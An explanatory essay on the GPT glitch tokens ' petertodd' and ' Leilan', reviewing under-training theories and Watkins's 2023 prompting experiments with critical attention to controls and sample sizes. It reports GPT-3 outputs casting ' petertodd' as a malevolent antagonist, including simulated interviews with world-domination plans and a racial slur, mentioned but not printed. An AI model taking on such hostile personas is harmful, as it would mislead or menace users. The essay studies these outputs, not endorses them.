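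Lao Mein instead suggests that the model learns to ignore these tokens because they don't help predict what follows. When an English article contains a stray Japanese word or a burst of encoding errors, the surrounding English is usually the best guide to the next English word, so training rewards the model for ignoring the odd token. This becomes a problem when a user asks what the token means, because the model has learned to ignore the very token the question is about. One exchange with ChatGPT fits this account. A commenter asked it "What is 龍喚士?" (the "dragon caller" token) and then told it to repeat the question. It answered "What is?"

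The two explanations differ on what happened to the embedding. If a token never appeared in training, its embedding hardly changed, but if it appeared thousands of times in useless places, training shaped the embedding to have little effect. Either could make a model fail to repeat the string, so we can't tell from the failures alone which explanation is right.

Lao Mein's zero counts are the best evidence that some tokens were excluded. 'EStreamFrame' comes before '@#&' in the vocabulary, so it must have been at least as frequent in the text used to build the tokenizer. But '@#&' occurs more than 3,300 times in OpenWebText, while 'EStreamFrame', 'cffffcc' and 'assetsadobe' never occur. Either OpenWebText lacks pages that the original WebText had, or OpenAI built the tokenizer from text that GPT-2 never trained on.

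The copy doesn't show which. According to OpenWebText2's *WebText Background*, the makers of OpenWebText removed near-duplicate documents and any document shorter than 128 tokens, and their collection stops at December 2017. Removing near-duplicates would cut an especially large share of these strings' occurrences, because product pages from one shop or log files from one game are nearly identical. If OpenAI counted pairs before a similar step and trained its model afterward, a string could go from common to rare without anyone deciding to exclude it.

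OpenWebText is also a better guide to GPT-2's training data than to that of the models in which people studied ' petertodd'. WebText was a minor part of GPT-3's training mix, so its strings probably reached GPT-3, but among far more text from other sources. GPT-J was trained on another collection, and its embedding for ' SolidGoldMagikarp' looks almost untouched by training. A token could be absent from one model's training text and present but uninformative in another's. On this evidence, Lao Mein is probably right that deliberate exclusion doesn't explain most glitch tokens. The more general claim that the model had little useful training on them holds either way.

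### How much the models learned about the two names

' petertodd' and ' Leilan' seem to have had some training. Neither is among the fifty tokens nearest GPT-J's centroid, but this is weak evidence on its own, because a token just outside that list could still have had very little training.

GPT-2's behaviour is more informative for ' petertodd'. A commenter ran an automatic search for prompts that did not contain the token but made GPT-2 as likely as possible to write it next. The prompts repeatedly included pieces of the name, such as 'ertodd' and ' Todd', and ' gmaxwell' also appeared. GPT-2 then continued with text that looked like chat between Bitcoin developers, including a line that began "petertodd: gmaxwell: and then we could have a proof of work" (proof of work is the computation that secures Bitcoin). Another continuation was laid out like an email from March 2016.

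The chat is weaker evidence than it seems, because a prompt that mentions ' gmaxwell' will push any continuation towards Bitcoin. A search for text that leads to ' petertodd' gives stronger evidence. It found his fellow developer's username, so GPT-2 had stored some link between the two names. The chat's layout also suggests an alternative to Maxwell's guess about why the username was common. Chat logs print the speaker's name at the start of every line, which could make a username common without any abuse or filtering, though nobody has shown that such logs were in the tokenizer's text.

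Lao Mein observed a related effect in GPT-2. Some rare tokens "take over" a completion, pulling it towards the one context where they appeared in training. The symbol 'ⓘ', which occurs mostly in lists of mineral sites, leads either to a vague answer about geology or to another list of sites. ' petertodd' and its fragment 'ertodd' lead to Bitcoin spam. The smallest GPT-2 model consistently produced this spam when given 'ertodd', but the largest rarely did. These tokens must have received some training, because an untrained embedding could not lead so reliably to the right subject.

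GPT-3's outputs showed traces of the same knowledge. When Watkins prompted davinci to name the subject of a poem about ' petertodd', its answers included "king of ethereum" and "coinbase", both references to cryptocurrency. The model received the string only as the number 37444, so it could not have inferred the link to cryptocurrency from the spelling. It may still have learned much more about the developer than this token could elicit, because text that calls him "Peter Todd" uses the ordinary tokens for a first name and a surname.

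There is less evidence for ' Leilan'. Many of GPT-3's completions described a dragon or a goddess, as the game does, and Rumbelow and Watkins found fan fiction about the character that could have been in the training text. The string also appears in the name of Tell Leilan, an archaeological site in Syria, and they suggested that this had led the model to confuse the game's character with the Mesopotamian goddess Ishtar. Both explanations assume that the model had learned something about the token.

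The word lists that a commenter on Rumbelow and Watkins's second post collected from text-davinci-003 include deities or mythology for ' Leilan', ' Skydragon', ' petertodd' and 'attRot'. 'attRot' is a variable name from Kerbal Space Program and has no connection to any god. If the model could associate it with mythology by accident, the goddess in the answers for ' Leilan' might come less from Puzzle & Dragons than it appears to.

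### What under-training leaves open

Watkins accepted that the theory might explain why token 37444 caused erratic behaviour, "but not why it caused *this kind* of erratic behaviour". The theory predicts failures to repeat the string, unstable answers and unrelated substitutes. It also allows for a stable theme, such as ChatGPT consistently substituting "distribute" for ' SolidGoldMagikarp', but it can't predict which theme will appear.

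Lao Mein half-jokingly suggested that models might link missing information with a menacing tone because of SCP Foundation stories. The SCP Foundation is a collaborative horror-fiction project written as laboratory reports, in which black bars hide names and other details, so sinister text often follows a missing word. A commenter found that a row of black bars could make a model switch to an SCP story in the middle of computer code, but Lao Mein gave the idea less than a 1% chance of having a significant effect on glitch tokens.

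Partial training could explain a hostile theme in a more ordinary way. If the few texts containing ' petertodd' came from bitter arguments about Bitcoin, the embedding might have picked up their tone as well as their subject. ' gmaxwell' is the natural comparison because Maxwell worked in the same field and described the same abuse. Its word list in text-davinci-003 began with neutral terms about cryptocurrency. Adding "immediately!" to the request to repeat a string drew the line about madness from ' petertodd', but Watkins got nothing he thought worth noting from any other glitch token this way. But he went on to prompt ' petertodd' far more than the others, so he would have been much less likely to find a character attached to ' gmaxwell'.

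## February to April 2023: the antagonist in ' petertodd' outputs

Watkins's interest in ' petertodd' began with a single reply in mid-January 2023. He was asking davinci-instruct-beta, at temperature 0, to repeat each suspect string, and he had always asked politely. To find out whether tone mattered, he changed the end of the request from "back to me." to "back to me immediately!" (He meant to be rude, but as he admitted a year later in *′ petertodd’’s last stand* (2024), he forgot to take out the "Please".) The next string on his list happened to be ' petertodd', and the model replied with a sentence spelled out in capitals, with a hyphen between the letters:

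"NOTHING IS FAIR IN THIS WORLD OF MADNESS!"

Watkins searched the web for the sentence and found nothing. Over the next three months he used ' petertodd' in mock interviews and in requests for poems, folktales and word lists, mostly with davinci-instruct-beta and the base model davinci. He published the results in April 2023 in *The ‘ petertodd’ phenomenon*, where he described the token as "some kind of Universal Antagonist" in those two models.

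His evidence includes both counts over 250 or more completions and single completions that he picked because they were striking. The write-up links to files of raw completions, some with controls that use randomly chosen tokens, but it gives control percentages only for text-davinci-003.

### The spelled-out replies

At temperature 0, the request with "immediately!" produced the sentence about madness only about half the time. Otherwise it produced an endless "N-n-n-n-n". Both replies start with N, which is not in "petertodd".

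Other replies from January had already shown that GPT-3 had learned something about the spelling of its tokens. Watkins's *The “spelling miracle”* takes its title from a December 2022 paper by Google researchers, who found that models that aren't given individual characters can spell almost perfectly if they are large enough. Watkins and a colleague, Joseph Bloom, later trained simple classifiers that predicted a token's first letter from its GPT-J embedding correctly more than 97% of the time. With ' petertodd', however, davinci-instruct-beta kept starting its spellings with N. Watkins asked it 100 times, at temperature 0.7, to spell the string in hyphenated capitals, and N was again a favourite first letter. One frequent result was a racial slur, which he attributed to the preference for N and the model's association of the token with words such as "xenophobe" and "bigot".

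The exact sentence about madness was partly luck. When Watkins repeated the request in late 2023, he got a loop of "NOTHING IS FAIRE NOW THAT IS" instead, again about as often as the row of N's. He then looked at the five highest-scoring tokens at each step, and could recover the January sentence only by picking a token other than the top one at five points.

| Text so far | Next token in the January sentence | Top-scoring token |
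|---|---|---|
| NOTHING IS FAIR- | I (26.4%) | E (27.2%) |
| …IN THIS WORLD | hyphen (38.2%) | line break (41.5%) |
| …OF MA- | D (22.2%) | K (25.2%) |
| …MADNESS | hyphen (38.1%) | line break (40.2%) |
| …MADNESS- | ! (27.7%) | line break (44.1%) |

The percentages are shares among the top five tokens, because OpenAI's service did not show the rest. The shares for the January sentence multiply to about 0.24%, so at temperature 1 the late-2023 model would have continued "NOTHING IS FAIR" with this exact sentence in at most two or three runs out of a thousand. But several of the alternatives had the same mood, including one that ended "Nothing is fair in this world of manipulation."

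The model had also changed during the year, so these figures only approximate the January model's behavior. The clearest sign was its response to another glitch token, '?????-?????-'. In early 2023, the model answered every request to repeat this string with an obscene insult. By late December, it gave the insult in 3 runs out of 100 and copied the string correctly in the other 97. Watkins concluded that OpenAI had trained the model further. A commenter suggested that a hardware or software change could have had the same effect, and nobody outside OpenAI can check which explanation is right.

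Watkins also tried starting the spelling himself. Given the opening "N-O-T-H-I-N-G-", davinci-instruct-beta wrote "NOTHING IS SAFER THAN MAKING THIS STRING LONGER THAN MAKING THIS STRING SHORTER". He also tried "E-V-E-R-Y-T-H-I-N-G" and "W-H-Y", as well as openings that amount to "petertodd says I want" and "petertodd says I will". Openings like the last two lead to declarations of desires or plans whatever name they contain, so the declarations provide little evidence about the token.

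Spelling requests also produced sinister text for other glitch tokens. For 'DeliveryDate', GPT-3 spelled out a sentence beginning "death is not a joke". For 'soType', it produced a warning that the reader was not safe and must leave "my computer", and for ' SolidGoldMagikarp', a complaint about being lonely. These are selected examples, but none of the three strings has any obvious connection with death or threats. The spelled-out replies are therefore among the weakest evidence for a character specific to ' petertodd', even though they drew Watkins to it.

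### Substitutes and word lists

Requests for ordinary prose gave more distinctive results, though this depended on the wording. When Watkins asked davinci-instruct-beta "What can you tell me about the string ' petertodd'?" at temperature 0.7, the answers often described another word, such as "minutemen", "nanometre", "neutrino", "nationalism" or "midnight". Watkins saw a strong preference for words beginning with "n" and no other theme.

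Watkins then asked the same model, at the same temperature, "So what's the deal with ' petertodd'?" This time it answered as if he had asked about a different word, most often "tyrant", "antagonist", "entitlement" or "neoliberalism". Other substitutes included "despot" and "nihilist". People open complaints with "what's the deal with", so some of the hostility may come from the question. But that can't explain all of it, because people complain about all sorts of things and the model kept to a narrow range of political and moral villains. Watkins did not report how often each substitute occurred or what the same question produced with an ordinary name.

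For word associations, he asked davinci-instruct-beta and text-davinci-003 to list 25 synonyms or words that came to mind on hearing the name. He also gave davinci, a base model, the opening "Synonyms for ' petertodd' include" 1,500 times at temperature 0.7 and collected the first word of each continuation. He found that the themes were stronger here than in the substitutes and differed between models. This method is fairer than most of the others because the model can produce any word, good or bad. But a model asked for a synonym of something it can't identify still has to write some word, and only a control could show what it writes by default.

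### Poems and folktales

Watkins's largest collection of readable text is a set of poems from davinci-instruct-beta. He prompted for them with "Please write a poem about petertodd." at temperature 0.7, putting the name in quotation marks for half of them, and archived one unedited run of 400. The extracts he published are about tyrants, decay, nuclear weapons, the end of the world and despair. One poem describes its subject as "Nastier than a rattlesnake / With a heart as cold as ice". Another is about a demon of war who turns out to be a broken boy wanting to go home.

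A request for a poem about an unknown name doesn't suggest a villain. Watkins also published several examples that did not fit the antagonist pattern, including a lover's lullaby and verses about a man who helped people, and he noted a lot of rambling with no particular mood. He judged the gloomy poems far more common but did not count them. He archived the whole run, so anyone could have counted them, which makes this better evidence than a selection alone.

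The base model, by contrast, rarely wrote a poem when asked, so Watkins placed the request inside a short dialogue with a friendly AI assistant and cut off the assistant's reply after "Sure, here is a poem about". Usually the model continued with "him" or "you", or avoided the name with phrases like "that word" and "the entity you asked for". When it did name a subject, its answers included "sovereign", "nuclear" and "the great leader", but also "Lord Noodle", "Mr Peebles" and a number of cryptocurrencies. A few of these are grand or ominous, but it would be hard to identify a single character from them.

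To generate folktales, Watkins prompted davinci with "Tell me the story of petertodd and the duck." at temperature 0.7, then replaced the duck with other animals. Many of the stories were cruel. In the duck stories, as he later summarised them, the Devil appears, someone ends up in a pool of blood, or the duck is tortured for eternity. In others, a wolf celebrates driving a sheep to suicide, and God is stuck in a loop of punishing a horse. The collection also has a drug-dealing rabbit and a bull called "Bi-polar", which are more absurd than evil.

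Traditional animal stories contain plenty of violence, and the base model had no instruction to be pleasant, so the question is how much more often ' petertodd' produced cruelty than another name would. Watkins gave no figure for this in the write-up. He did describe a contrast with ' Leilan', whose animal stories tended to be gentle. That makes it less likely that the format alone caused the cruelty, though an ordinary name would have been a better comparison than another glitch token with its own theme.

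One of the few reported frequencies is for a simpler prompt, "This is the tale of petertodd and". Out of 250 completions from davinci-instruct-beta at temperature 0.7, almost 20% involved a quest to conquer, rule or destroy the world or the universe. Watkins called this the dominant theme, and it may well have been the most common one, but about four out of five completions were about something else. In the base model's single completion at temperature 0, ' petertodd' saved the world. A story that begins "This is the tale of" needs a hero or a villain, so it isn't surprising that the models used the name for both.

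### Which character is most like ' petertodd'?

Watkins got his clearest numbers by asking davinci-instruct-beta to match the token with a well-known character. He reused the dialogue with the friendly assistant and asked which character from the Bible was "most closely related" to ' petertodd', requesting a single name. He also wrote the start of the answer, so the model only had to supply the name. He ran this 250 times at temperature 0.7, then replaced the Bible with each of eleven other sources.

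| Source | Most frequent answer | Next most frequent |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor Who | The Master, 151 | The Doctor, 55; Daleks, 17 |
| Tarot cards | The Tower, 142 | The Devil, 35; The Fool, 19 |
| Star Trek | Q, 131 | The Borg, 11; Data, 9 |
| Star Wars | Darth Sidious, 93 | Jar Jar Binks, 40; Darth Vader, 39 |
| Harry Potter | Voldemort, 89 | Albus Dumbledore, 25; Severus Snape, 22 |
| The Lord of the Rings | Sauron, 78 | Gollum, 71; the Balrog, 20 |
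| Shakespeare | Iago, 78 | Macbeth, 20; King Lear and Hamlet, 13 each |
| The Bible | Satan, 75 | Judas Iscariot, 22; the Devil, 15 |
| Greek mythology | Prometheus, 60 | Hades, 13; Eris, 12 |
| Hindu deities | Shiva, 58 | Vishnu, 48; Brahma, 41 |
| Comic books | Ultron, 53 | Galactus, 18; Doctor Doom, 14 |
| The Simpsons | Mr Burns, 47 | Ned Flanders and Nelson Muntz, 28 each |

The counts for comic books add up to 273 instead of 250, so they can't give a reliable percentage. In the other runs, the leading answer's share ranges from 19% (Mr Burns) to 60% (The Master).

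In nine of the twelve rows the leading answer is an antagonist, if that includes Q, a nearly all-powerful being who torments the crew in Star Trek. The Tower also fits loosely, since the card traditionally stands for sudden and violent upheaval. In the Bible run, Satan, the Devil, Lucifer and the Antichrist add up to 112 answers, or 45%, and Judas brings the total to 134. The question doesn't mention evil, and the surrounding dialogue describes a friendly assistant. The model also didn't just pick the most famous characters. Jesus, Frodo, Harry Potter and Luke Skywalker are not among the answers Watkins listed by name, though his "other" categories, which hold 46 to 80 answers in those four runs, may include a few such answers.

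Some rows fit the antagonist pattern poorly. Shiva has a role as destroyer, but Shiva (23%), Vishnu (19%) and Brahma (16%) are the three best-known male gods of Hinduism and have fairly close shares. A model simply naming famous gods would give much the same result. Prometheus stole fire to help humanity. Jar Jar Binks, a clumsy comic character, had a slightly larger share than Darth Vader.

In The Simpsons, Mr Burns is a villain and Nelson Muntz a bully, but Ned Flanders is a kindly neighbour. Ned and Nelson both start with N, and together they have more answers than Mr Burns. The preference for N that Watkins saw in other outputs of this model could explain these answers. It could also explain Nimrod (9 answers) and Nadab (4) in the Bible run, since Nadab is an obscure figure whom few people would otherwise name. Watkins did not test this explanation, and it wouldn't account for Satan or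 Voldemort.

The write-up gives no results for the same questions with a made-up name. If "petertogg" also produced Q half the time, because Q is a natural answer for something unidentifiable, the Star Trek row would mean very little. The Master's high score is a similar case. Watkins suggested that it comes partly from Doctor Who having one hero and one recurring enemy, so a model that tends to answer with either role has few possible names.

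Still, a control would have to produce villains across very different sources to explain away the whole table. The character questions are therefore the best evidence that davinci-instruct-beta connected ' petertodd' with antagonists. This evidence applies only to that model, since text-davinci-003 gave milder answers to the same questions.

### The "planet" prompt and the interviews

The most quoted ' petertodd' outputs come from prompts that already contained a character. Watkins, who had come to think of the token as a "semantic black hole", gave davinci the opening "If ' petertodd' were an astronomical object, it would be a" at temperature 0.7. The output continued with "planet", followed by a joke about how hard it is to make ' petertodd' do anything it doesn't want to, a line calling it "a self-modifying loop", and a list of ordinary kinds of help that ' petertodd' would not give.

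Watkins cut the completion off after "self-modifying loop", used everything up to that point as his new prompt, and generated again. He reported that this longer prompt reliably produced extreme text, "a kind of psychotic malevolence". The model was now responding to a description of a stubborn, self-modifying thing as well as to the name, and a base model would be expected to continue in the same vein. Trying another name in the same longer prompt could have separated the two influences, but the write-up describes no such run.

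He also published a long list of "memorable lines" from this and other prompts. Many follow a familiar pattern. A commenter noticed that "' petertodd' doesn't sleep, it waits" is a Chuck Norris joke with the name changed. Several lines about having no pity and never stopping come almost word for word from the film *The Terminator*. Others are flat or silly, such as "' petertodd' is the 'I' in 'Team'", and one calls ' petertodd' "neither good nor evil". Once a text contains several sentences in a row beginning "' petertodd' is", a base model will keep producing the kind of boasts that are common on the internet.

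The simulated interviews have the same problem, but worse. Watkins opened one with "In conversation with the deity ' petertodd'" and asked the god about its policy towards Earth and humanity. He chose "deity" because so many completions had already associated the token with one. One run of davinci produced a cold, practical god. Another produced a dull official who called himself an "absorptive capacity maximizer", and Watkins rewound that run to ask what the term meant. In a third, the god changed its name to the Japanese for Zeus, another glitch token from Puzzle & Dragons. Elsewhere the model treated the prompt as an interview with the creator of a fantasy world, who described ' petertodd' as a troll god of the internet.

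To give the model less to work with, Watkins replaced "deity" with "entity" and had the character begin its answer with "I am". The model produced a long passage about the loss of the self. He recognised that "entity" still suggests a god, a spirit or an AI. In an interview with a "linguistic entity", he described the character in his questions as part cryptocurrency developer, part dark wizard and part monster, and told it that it had surfaced inside an advanced language model. The model responded with plans for world domination, which Watkins called "not that surprising". The interviews show how fluently davinci could play a part. They are much weaker evidence about the token than the character questions are, because the prompts supplied most of the character and each interview is a single run.

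### Entropy

Watkins noticed that entropy, the physical measure of disorder, kept coming up in ' petertodd' completions, and he concluded that davinci and davinci-instruct-beta strongly associated the token with it. His examples came from different kinds of prompt:

- The interview about the loss of the self ended with an epilogue signed by an entity called ' Entropy'.
- One completion of the "planet" prompt called ' petertodd' the embodiment of entropy.
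- A tale from davinci-instruct-beta mentioned a "singularity of entropy".
- With nothing but the name as a prompt, a completion included a statement of the third law of thermodynamics, which concerns the entropy of a perfect crystal.
- When Watkins asked a simulated ' petertodd' about its tentacles, davinci repeatedly changed its name to "entropy", "entropius" or something similar.
- A prompt to davinci-instruct-beta that paired ' petertodd' with Metatron, an angel from Jewish tradition who also appears in Puzzle & Dragons, turned the name into "Entropy".

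The tentacle prompt is the most interesting item, because Watkins described the substitution as reliable and the question has nothing to do with physics. He gave no frequency for the others. He had read thousands of completions by then, and anyone who reads that many will find some word that recurs. In another example, which did not involve the token, Watkins asked ChatGPT for a story idea about an "absorptive capacity maximizer", and it suggested an "entropy singularity", which his phrase alone could have prompted.

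Watkins offered a reason for the connection with entropy. If humanity, with all its building and organising, is the protagonist of the text that GPT-3 learned from, then disorder is its natural cosmic enemy, and a token that stands for antagonism would become associated with entropy as well. A more ordinary possibility is that the association came from discussions among Bitcoin developers, where the word is common because cryptographers use "entropy" for the unpredictability of a secret key. Most of Watkins's examples are about physics or destruction rather than keys, which counts somewhat against this, but a model can easily move from one sense of a word to another. Neither explanation has been tested.

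### Artificial intelligence, with controls

Watkins compared ' petertodd' with other names most carefully on the AI theme. He used text-davinci-003, which generally described the token in kinder terms than the other two models did. His two controls were "petertogg", a made-up name that looks similar but is split into several ordinary tokens, and ' gmaxwell', the glitch token that matches Greg Maxwell's username.

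| Prompt, with the name in the gap | What Watkins counted | ' petertodd' | "petertogg" | ' gmaxwell' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Tell me something reassuring about …" | Powerful AI system | About 15% | 0 | 0 |
| "What do you get when you cross … with language?" | AI | About 35% | About 4% | 6% |
| "What do you get if you allowed … to steer human civilisation?" | AI or computer algorithms | Almost 60% | About 4% | About 4% |
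| The same question about civilisation | Ultron | Almost 25% | 0 | 0 |

Ultron is a robot villain from Marvel comics. In the completions that offered reassurance, the AI system was usually named Proteus, after the shape-changing Greek god. Proteus is also the name of the computer in Dean Koontz's novel *Demon Seed*, so the name may have led GPT-3 to write about AI.

These differences are too large to be chance. Watkins's files typically hold 250 completions per prompt, which gives a margin of error of about six percentage points for 35% and about three for 6%. The difference between the two controls, 4% and 6%, could easily be chance.

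The questions clearly favour certain answers. One asks what would happen if a thing steered civilisation, which is a common science-fiction plot, and Watkins acknowledged that this wording influenced the result. But the controls used the same wording and produced mentions of AI only about 4% of the time. For this question, Watkins included computer algorithms in the ' petertodd' count but reported only mentions of AI for the controls, which may exaggerate the gap a little but could hardly account for all of it.

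The ' gmaxwell' control also rules out two simple explanations. If every glitch token, or every token connected with Bitcoin, made text-davinci-003 write about AI, ' gmaxwell' should have done so too. But Watkins reported no other glitch token for comparison, and some of the rest might well produce text about AI, gods or different themes.

The association also depended on the kind of request. Haiku about ' petertodd' from text-davinci-003 included several cheerful ones about robots and Ultron, but in a run of 2,000 poems from the same model only seven mentioned Ultron. Most of the 2,000 were about other names the model had substituted, especially ' Leilan'. The token seems to have made several substitutes likely, and the subject of the request affected which one appeared. Once the model had chosen Ultron, the rest of the text was bound to be about AI.

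Watkins also offered weaker evidence. At temperature 0.7, davinci-instruct-beta occasionally gave "negatron" as the square root of ' petertodd'. The word is an old synonym for "electron", but Watkins thought it more likely came from a character in the television series *Power Rangers*. A simpler explanation is that this model often substituted words beginning with "n", including "neutron" and "neutrino".

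Watkins then asked text-davinci-003 "So, what's the deal with petertodd and Negatron?", also at temperature 0.7. In 10% of completions, ' petertodd' was a powerful or renegade AI or the creator of one, and Ultron appeared in 5%. He pointed out that Negatron is a samurai, not a robot. But the name is one letter away from Megatron, the robot villain of *Transformers*, and he gave no figures for a prompt that paired Negatron with a different name.

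Watkins also prompted text-davinci-003 at temperature 0 to "simply repeat after me: petertodd". It output "Kerrigan", a StarCraft character, and when he changed the wording slightly, "Kurzweil", the surname of the futurist Ray Kurzweil. These look like the unrelated substitutes that many glitch tokens produced in January. Watkins saw a shared idea of ascending to godhood in them, but two wrong words from two prompts can't support that.

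In another example, on 13 February 2023, Watkins asked ChatGPT for a poem about ' petertodd', and it wrote one that seemed to be about itself. He suspected that the model was treating the token as a blank and writing about itself for lack of a subject, but he rejected this after a further check. Strings that resembled ' petertodd' did not lead to poems about ChatGPT either. These were sensible controls, but they concerned a single poem, and he could not collect more because OpenAI changed ChatGPT the next day.

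### Bitcoin and other ordinary outputs

Cryptocurrency appeared in the outputs of all the GPT-3 models that Watkins tested. Some of davinci-instruct-beta's poems were about it, and davinci's list of poem subjects included the cryptocurrencies XMR (Monero), NEM and Nxt and the Bitcoin researcher Paul Sztorc. Many of text-davinci-003's reassuring completions were about cryptocurrency or technology companies, as they were for ' gmaxwell'. Watkins wrote that completions often fell into a "cryptocurrency basin".

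Only these outputs in the pattern have an obvious real-world source. Like the Bitcoin spam from GPT-2, they suggest that the token had received some training. They also show that the villain was one of several things the token could produce, along with physics terms starting with "n", evasive pronouns and rambling.

After 14 February 2023, ChatGPT answered requests for a poem about ' petertodd' with light verse praising the Bitcoin developer, and the villain and mystical poetry disappeared. Watkins thought the new version was probably receiving the name as three tokens, ' pet', 'erto' and 'dd', instead of one, and had learned to connect those pieces with "Peter" and "Todd".

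The Bitcoin outputs could also help test the idea that the token picked up its hostility from bitter arguments about Bitcoin. If it did, completions that mention cryptocurrency should be hostile at least as often as those that don't. Watkins described the cryptocurrency poems as a separate strand from the gloomy ones, which counts slightly against the idea, but he did not compare their tone systematically. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-3 models in January 2024, so nobody can generate new completions, but the 400 archived poems would be enough for a first attempt.

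## February to April 2023: the goddess in ' Leilan' outputs

Watkins also asked text-davinci-003 for a poem about ' petertodd', and the model almost always wrote about someone else. One reply was introduced as a poem about Skydragon, described a sunset over the sea, and mentioned a mysterious creature and the "power of Leilan" only in its last verse. Watkins calls such a switch of names a transposition. This poem contains two, from ' petertodd' to ' Skydragon' in the title and then to ' Leilan' in the last verse.

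' Leilan' was at first a minor item on Rumbelow and Watkins's lists, one of many tokens that davinci-instruct-beta failed to repeat. By April, Watkins had collected poems, stories and word counts from three GPT-3 models. He concluded in *The ‘ petertodd’ phenomenon* that all three "unambiguously" linked the token to a Great Mother Goddess, though his word counts support the link to a goddess better than the link to a mother.

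### Poems that changed their subject

To see how often the subject changed, Watkins ran one prompt 2,000 times on text-davinci-003 at temperature 0.7. The prompt was the unfinished dialogue he had used to get poem subjects from davinci.

| Name mentioned | Poems | Share of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| ' Leilan' | 1,042 | 52.1% |
| ' Pyrrha' | 488 | 24.4% |
| ' Skydragon' | 485 | 24.3% |
| ' Tsukuyomi' | 168 | 8.4% |
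| ' petertodd' | 12 | 0.6% |
| ' Ultron' | 7 | 0.4% |

The write-up mistakenly gives the share for ' petertodd' as 6%. The shares add up to more than 100% because some poems mention more than one name. They apply only to this exact prompt, since Watkins got clearly different results when he put quotation marks around ' petertodd'.

Leilan, Skydragon and the moon god Tsukuyomi all come from Puzzle & Dragons. Watkins first assumed that Pyrrha, a queen in Greek mythology, did too, but later traced the token to Pyrrha Nikos, a warrior in the animated series *RWBY*. The model used one of a handful of rare fantasy names as the subject of its poem, whereas a model that simply lacked a subject could have used a common one such as love or the sea.

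The output embeddings may explain part of this. The output rows of rarely seen tokens point in a similar direction, so an odd input like ' petertodd' could shift the model's final vector in a way that raises all their scores together, and a rare name gets the highest score. That would fit the way many glitch tokens led GPT-3 to other glitch tokens, but it wouldn't explain why ' Leilan' came up twice as often as ' Skydragon'.

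Watkins saw ' petertodd' turn into almost every other glitch token, but for months he saw none turn into ' petertodd', so he had the impression that the change only went one way. The first exception came in July 2023, when a prompt about 'reportprint' and ' gmaxwell' led to an invented story about the early days of Bitcoin. That is about the most likely place for Todd's username to appear, since the prompt included Maxwell's.

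Most of the poems praise their subject for courage, wisdom or beauty. This praise is weak evidence about ' Leilan', because text-davinci-003 wrote that way about nearly anything, including Ultron.

Many of the poems call Leilan a goddess of the moon, though others make her a dragon or a sea creature with "coral scales". Watkins then left ' petertodd' out of the prompt and asked davinci-instruct-beta and text-davinci-003 for 250 poems each with "Please write a poem about Leilan." These poems also describe a goddess of the moon, beauty and love. One by davinci-instruct-beta calls her "a sister to the sun". ChatGPT also portrayed her as a moon goddess until OpenAI changed the model on 14 February.

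The two sets of poems are not independent evidence. Once text-davinci-003 writes ' Leilan' as the subject of a poem, the token becomes part of the text the model continues, so the rest of the poem is about Leilan whatever the user asked for.

### "Leilan is the archetype of"

To get outputs that were easier to count, Watkins prompted each of the three models with "Leilan is the archetype of" and collected 500 completions at temperature 0.7. The table gives the percentage of completions that mention each theme.

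| Theme | text-davinci-003 | davinci-instruct-beta | davinci |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goddess | 93% | 67% | 43% |
| Motherhood | 66% | 58% | 32% |
| Fertility | 87% | 16% | 8% |
| Mesopotamia | 87% | 1% | 6% |
| War | 26% | 6% | 15% |
| Love | 15% | 6% | 5% |
| Moon | 8% | 10% | 3% |

The opening makes this kind of answer more likely. "Archetype" is common in writing about Jung, myth and tarot, where the Great Mother is a stock example, and Leilan looks like a Near Eastern woman's name. Watkins reported no runs with an ordinary or made-up name in the same sentence, so "Leila is the archetype of" might also produce a goddess half the time. The closest thing to a control is the same opening with ' petertodd', which led to heroes and antiheroes at temperature 0. This suggests that the word "archetype" isn't enough by itself to produce a goddess, but it could easily be enough with a female-sounding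 name.

Even so, 43% is high for davinci, a base model whose completions often drift off topic. With 500 completions, the margin of error on that figure is about four percentage points, so the differences between models in the top four rows are mostly real. The goddess is the only theme common in all three.

Nearly all of the text-davinci-003 outputs mention Mesopotamia, while almost none from the other two models do. The same share of text-davinci-003 outputs, 87%, mention fertility, which suggests that the model had settled on one phrase, something like "the Mesopotamian goddess of fertility", and repeated it with small variations. The two figures are therefore best read as one strong preference in that model, not as separate findings.

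At temperature 0, the models also gave Leilan titles and cities. The base model called her the "Queen of Heaven", a title of the Egyptian goddess Isis and of Ishtar, the Mesopotamian goddess also called Inanna. text-davinci-003 made her patron of Uruk, Inanna's city. Two completions made her patron of Tyre, in modern Lebanon. Tyre's patron was the god Melqart, although people there also worshipped Astarte, whom scholars often link with Ishtar. Many of davinci-instruct-beta's completions mentioned Isis. No traditional mythology has a goddess called Leilan, so the models were giving her other goddesses' attributes.

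The last row of the table is hard to reconcile with the poems. The Moon appears in at most one in ten of these completions, yet Watkins thought of Leilan first as a lunar goddess. A likely reason is that poems often mention moonlight. The poem introduced as being about Skydragon also has the moon shining on the shore, as part of the scenery.

### Leilan in stories

The animal folktales about Leilan were much gentler than those about ' petertodd'. They usually had a young girl who nurses a wounded creature back to health and becomes its best friend. But a female name may be enough to produce a kind girl in a children's story, and Watkins published no counts and no tales with an ordinary girl's name for comparison.

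Leilan was sometimes male. Asked for "the tale of petertodd and", text-davinci-003 tended to tell the tale of Leilan instead, and in about a fifth of those cases Leilan was a brave and noble man. A commenter asked the same model for a story about ' petertodd' and its fragment ' ertodd', and it wrote about two brothers, both called Leilan. One controlled wind and air, and the other controlled earth and water. When Watkins tried a similar prompt, he got siblings who meet a fox god, also called Leilan, and two gods who become friends. Most of these characters are divine or magical, but they share little else with the mother goddess.

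When prompted with "This is the tale of Leilan and petertodd.", davinci-instruct-beta often wrote about twin gods of light and dark, or of fire and ice. In some versions the two had lived in harmony before falling out. The website Ecstatic Integration quotes a story in which "the wise Being of Light" fights "the powerful Being of Darkness" for aeons, and another in which jealousy and dark magic drive apart two sisters, Pirena and Laila. When Watkins changed the opening to "Once upon a time, petertodd and Leilan", the estrangement became even more prominent.

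Some of the tales were set in the world of *My Little Pony*, a children's cartoon series that may be one source of the plot. The series has two royal sisters, one who raises the sun and one who raises the moon, and the younger turns to darkness out of jealousy. Similar plots are common in fantasy writing. A prompt for "the tale of" two unfamiliar names leaves their relationship open, and feuding twins are an easy way to fill it in. Watkins did not give the share of tales in which the pair were enemies, or show what "This is the tale of Leilan and gmaxwell" produced. Either would help show whether the rivalry came from the names or from a common fantasy plot.

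The characters' roles in the plot are harder to attribute to the format. Watkins had the base model simulate Leilan and ' petertodd' describing each other. She said he stood for "death, destruction, and entropy" and made her vines wilt, and his remarks about her were obscene. Other completions described the couple's children, among them the heir to a divine soul that could destroy the world and a "cybernetic organism" that wanted to protect all life on Earth. These are selected outputs, but Leilan sides with growing things in every example of the pair that Watkins describes from the older models.

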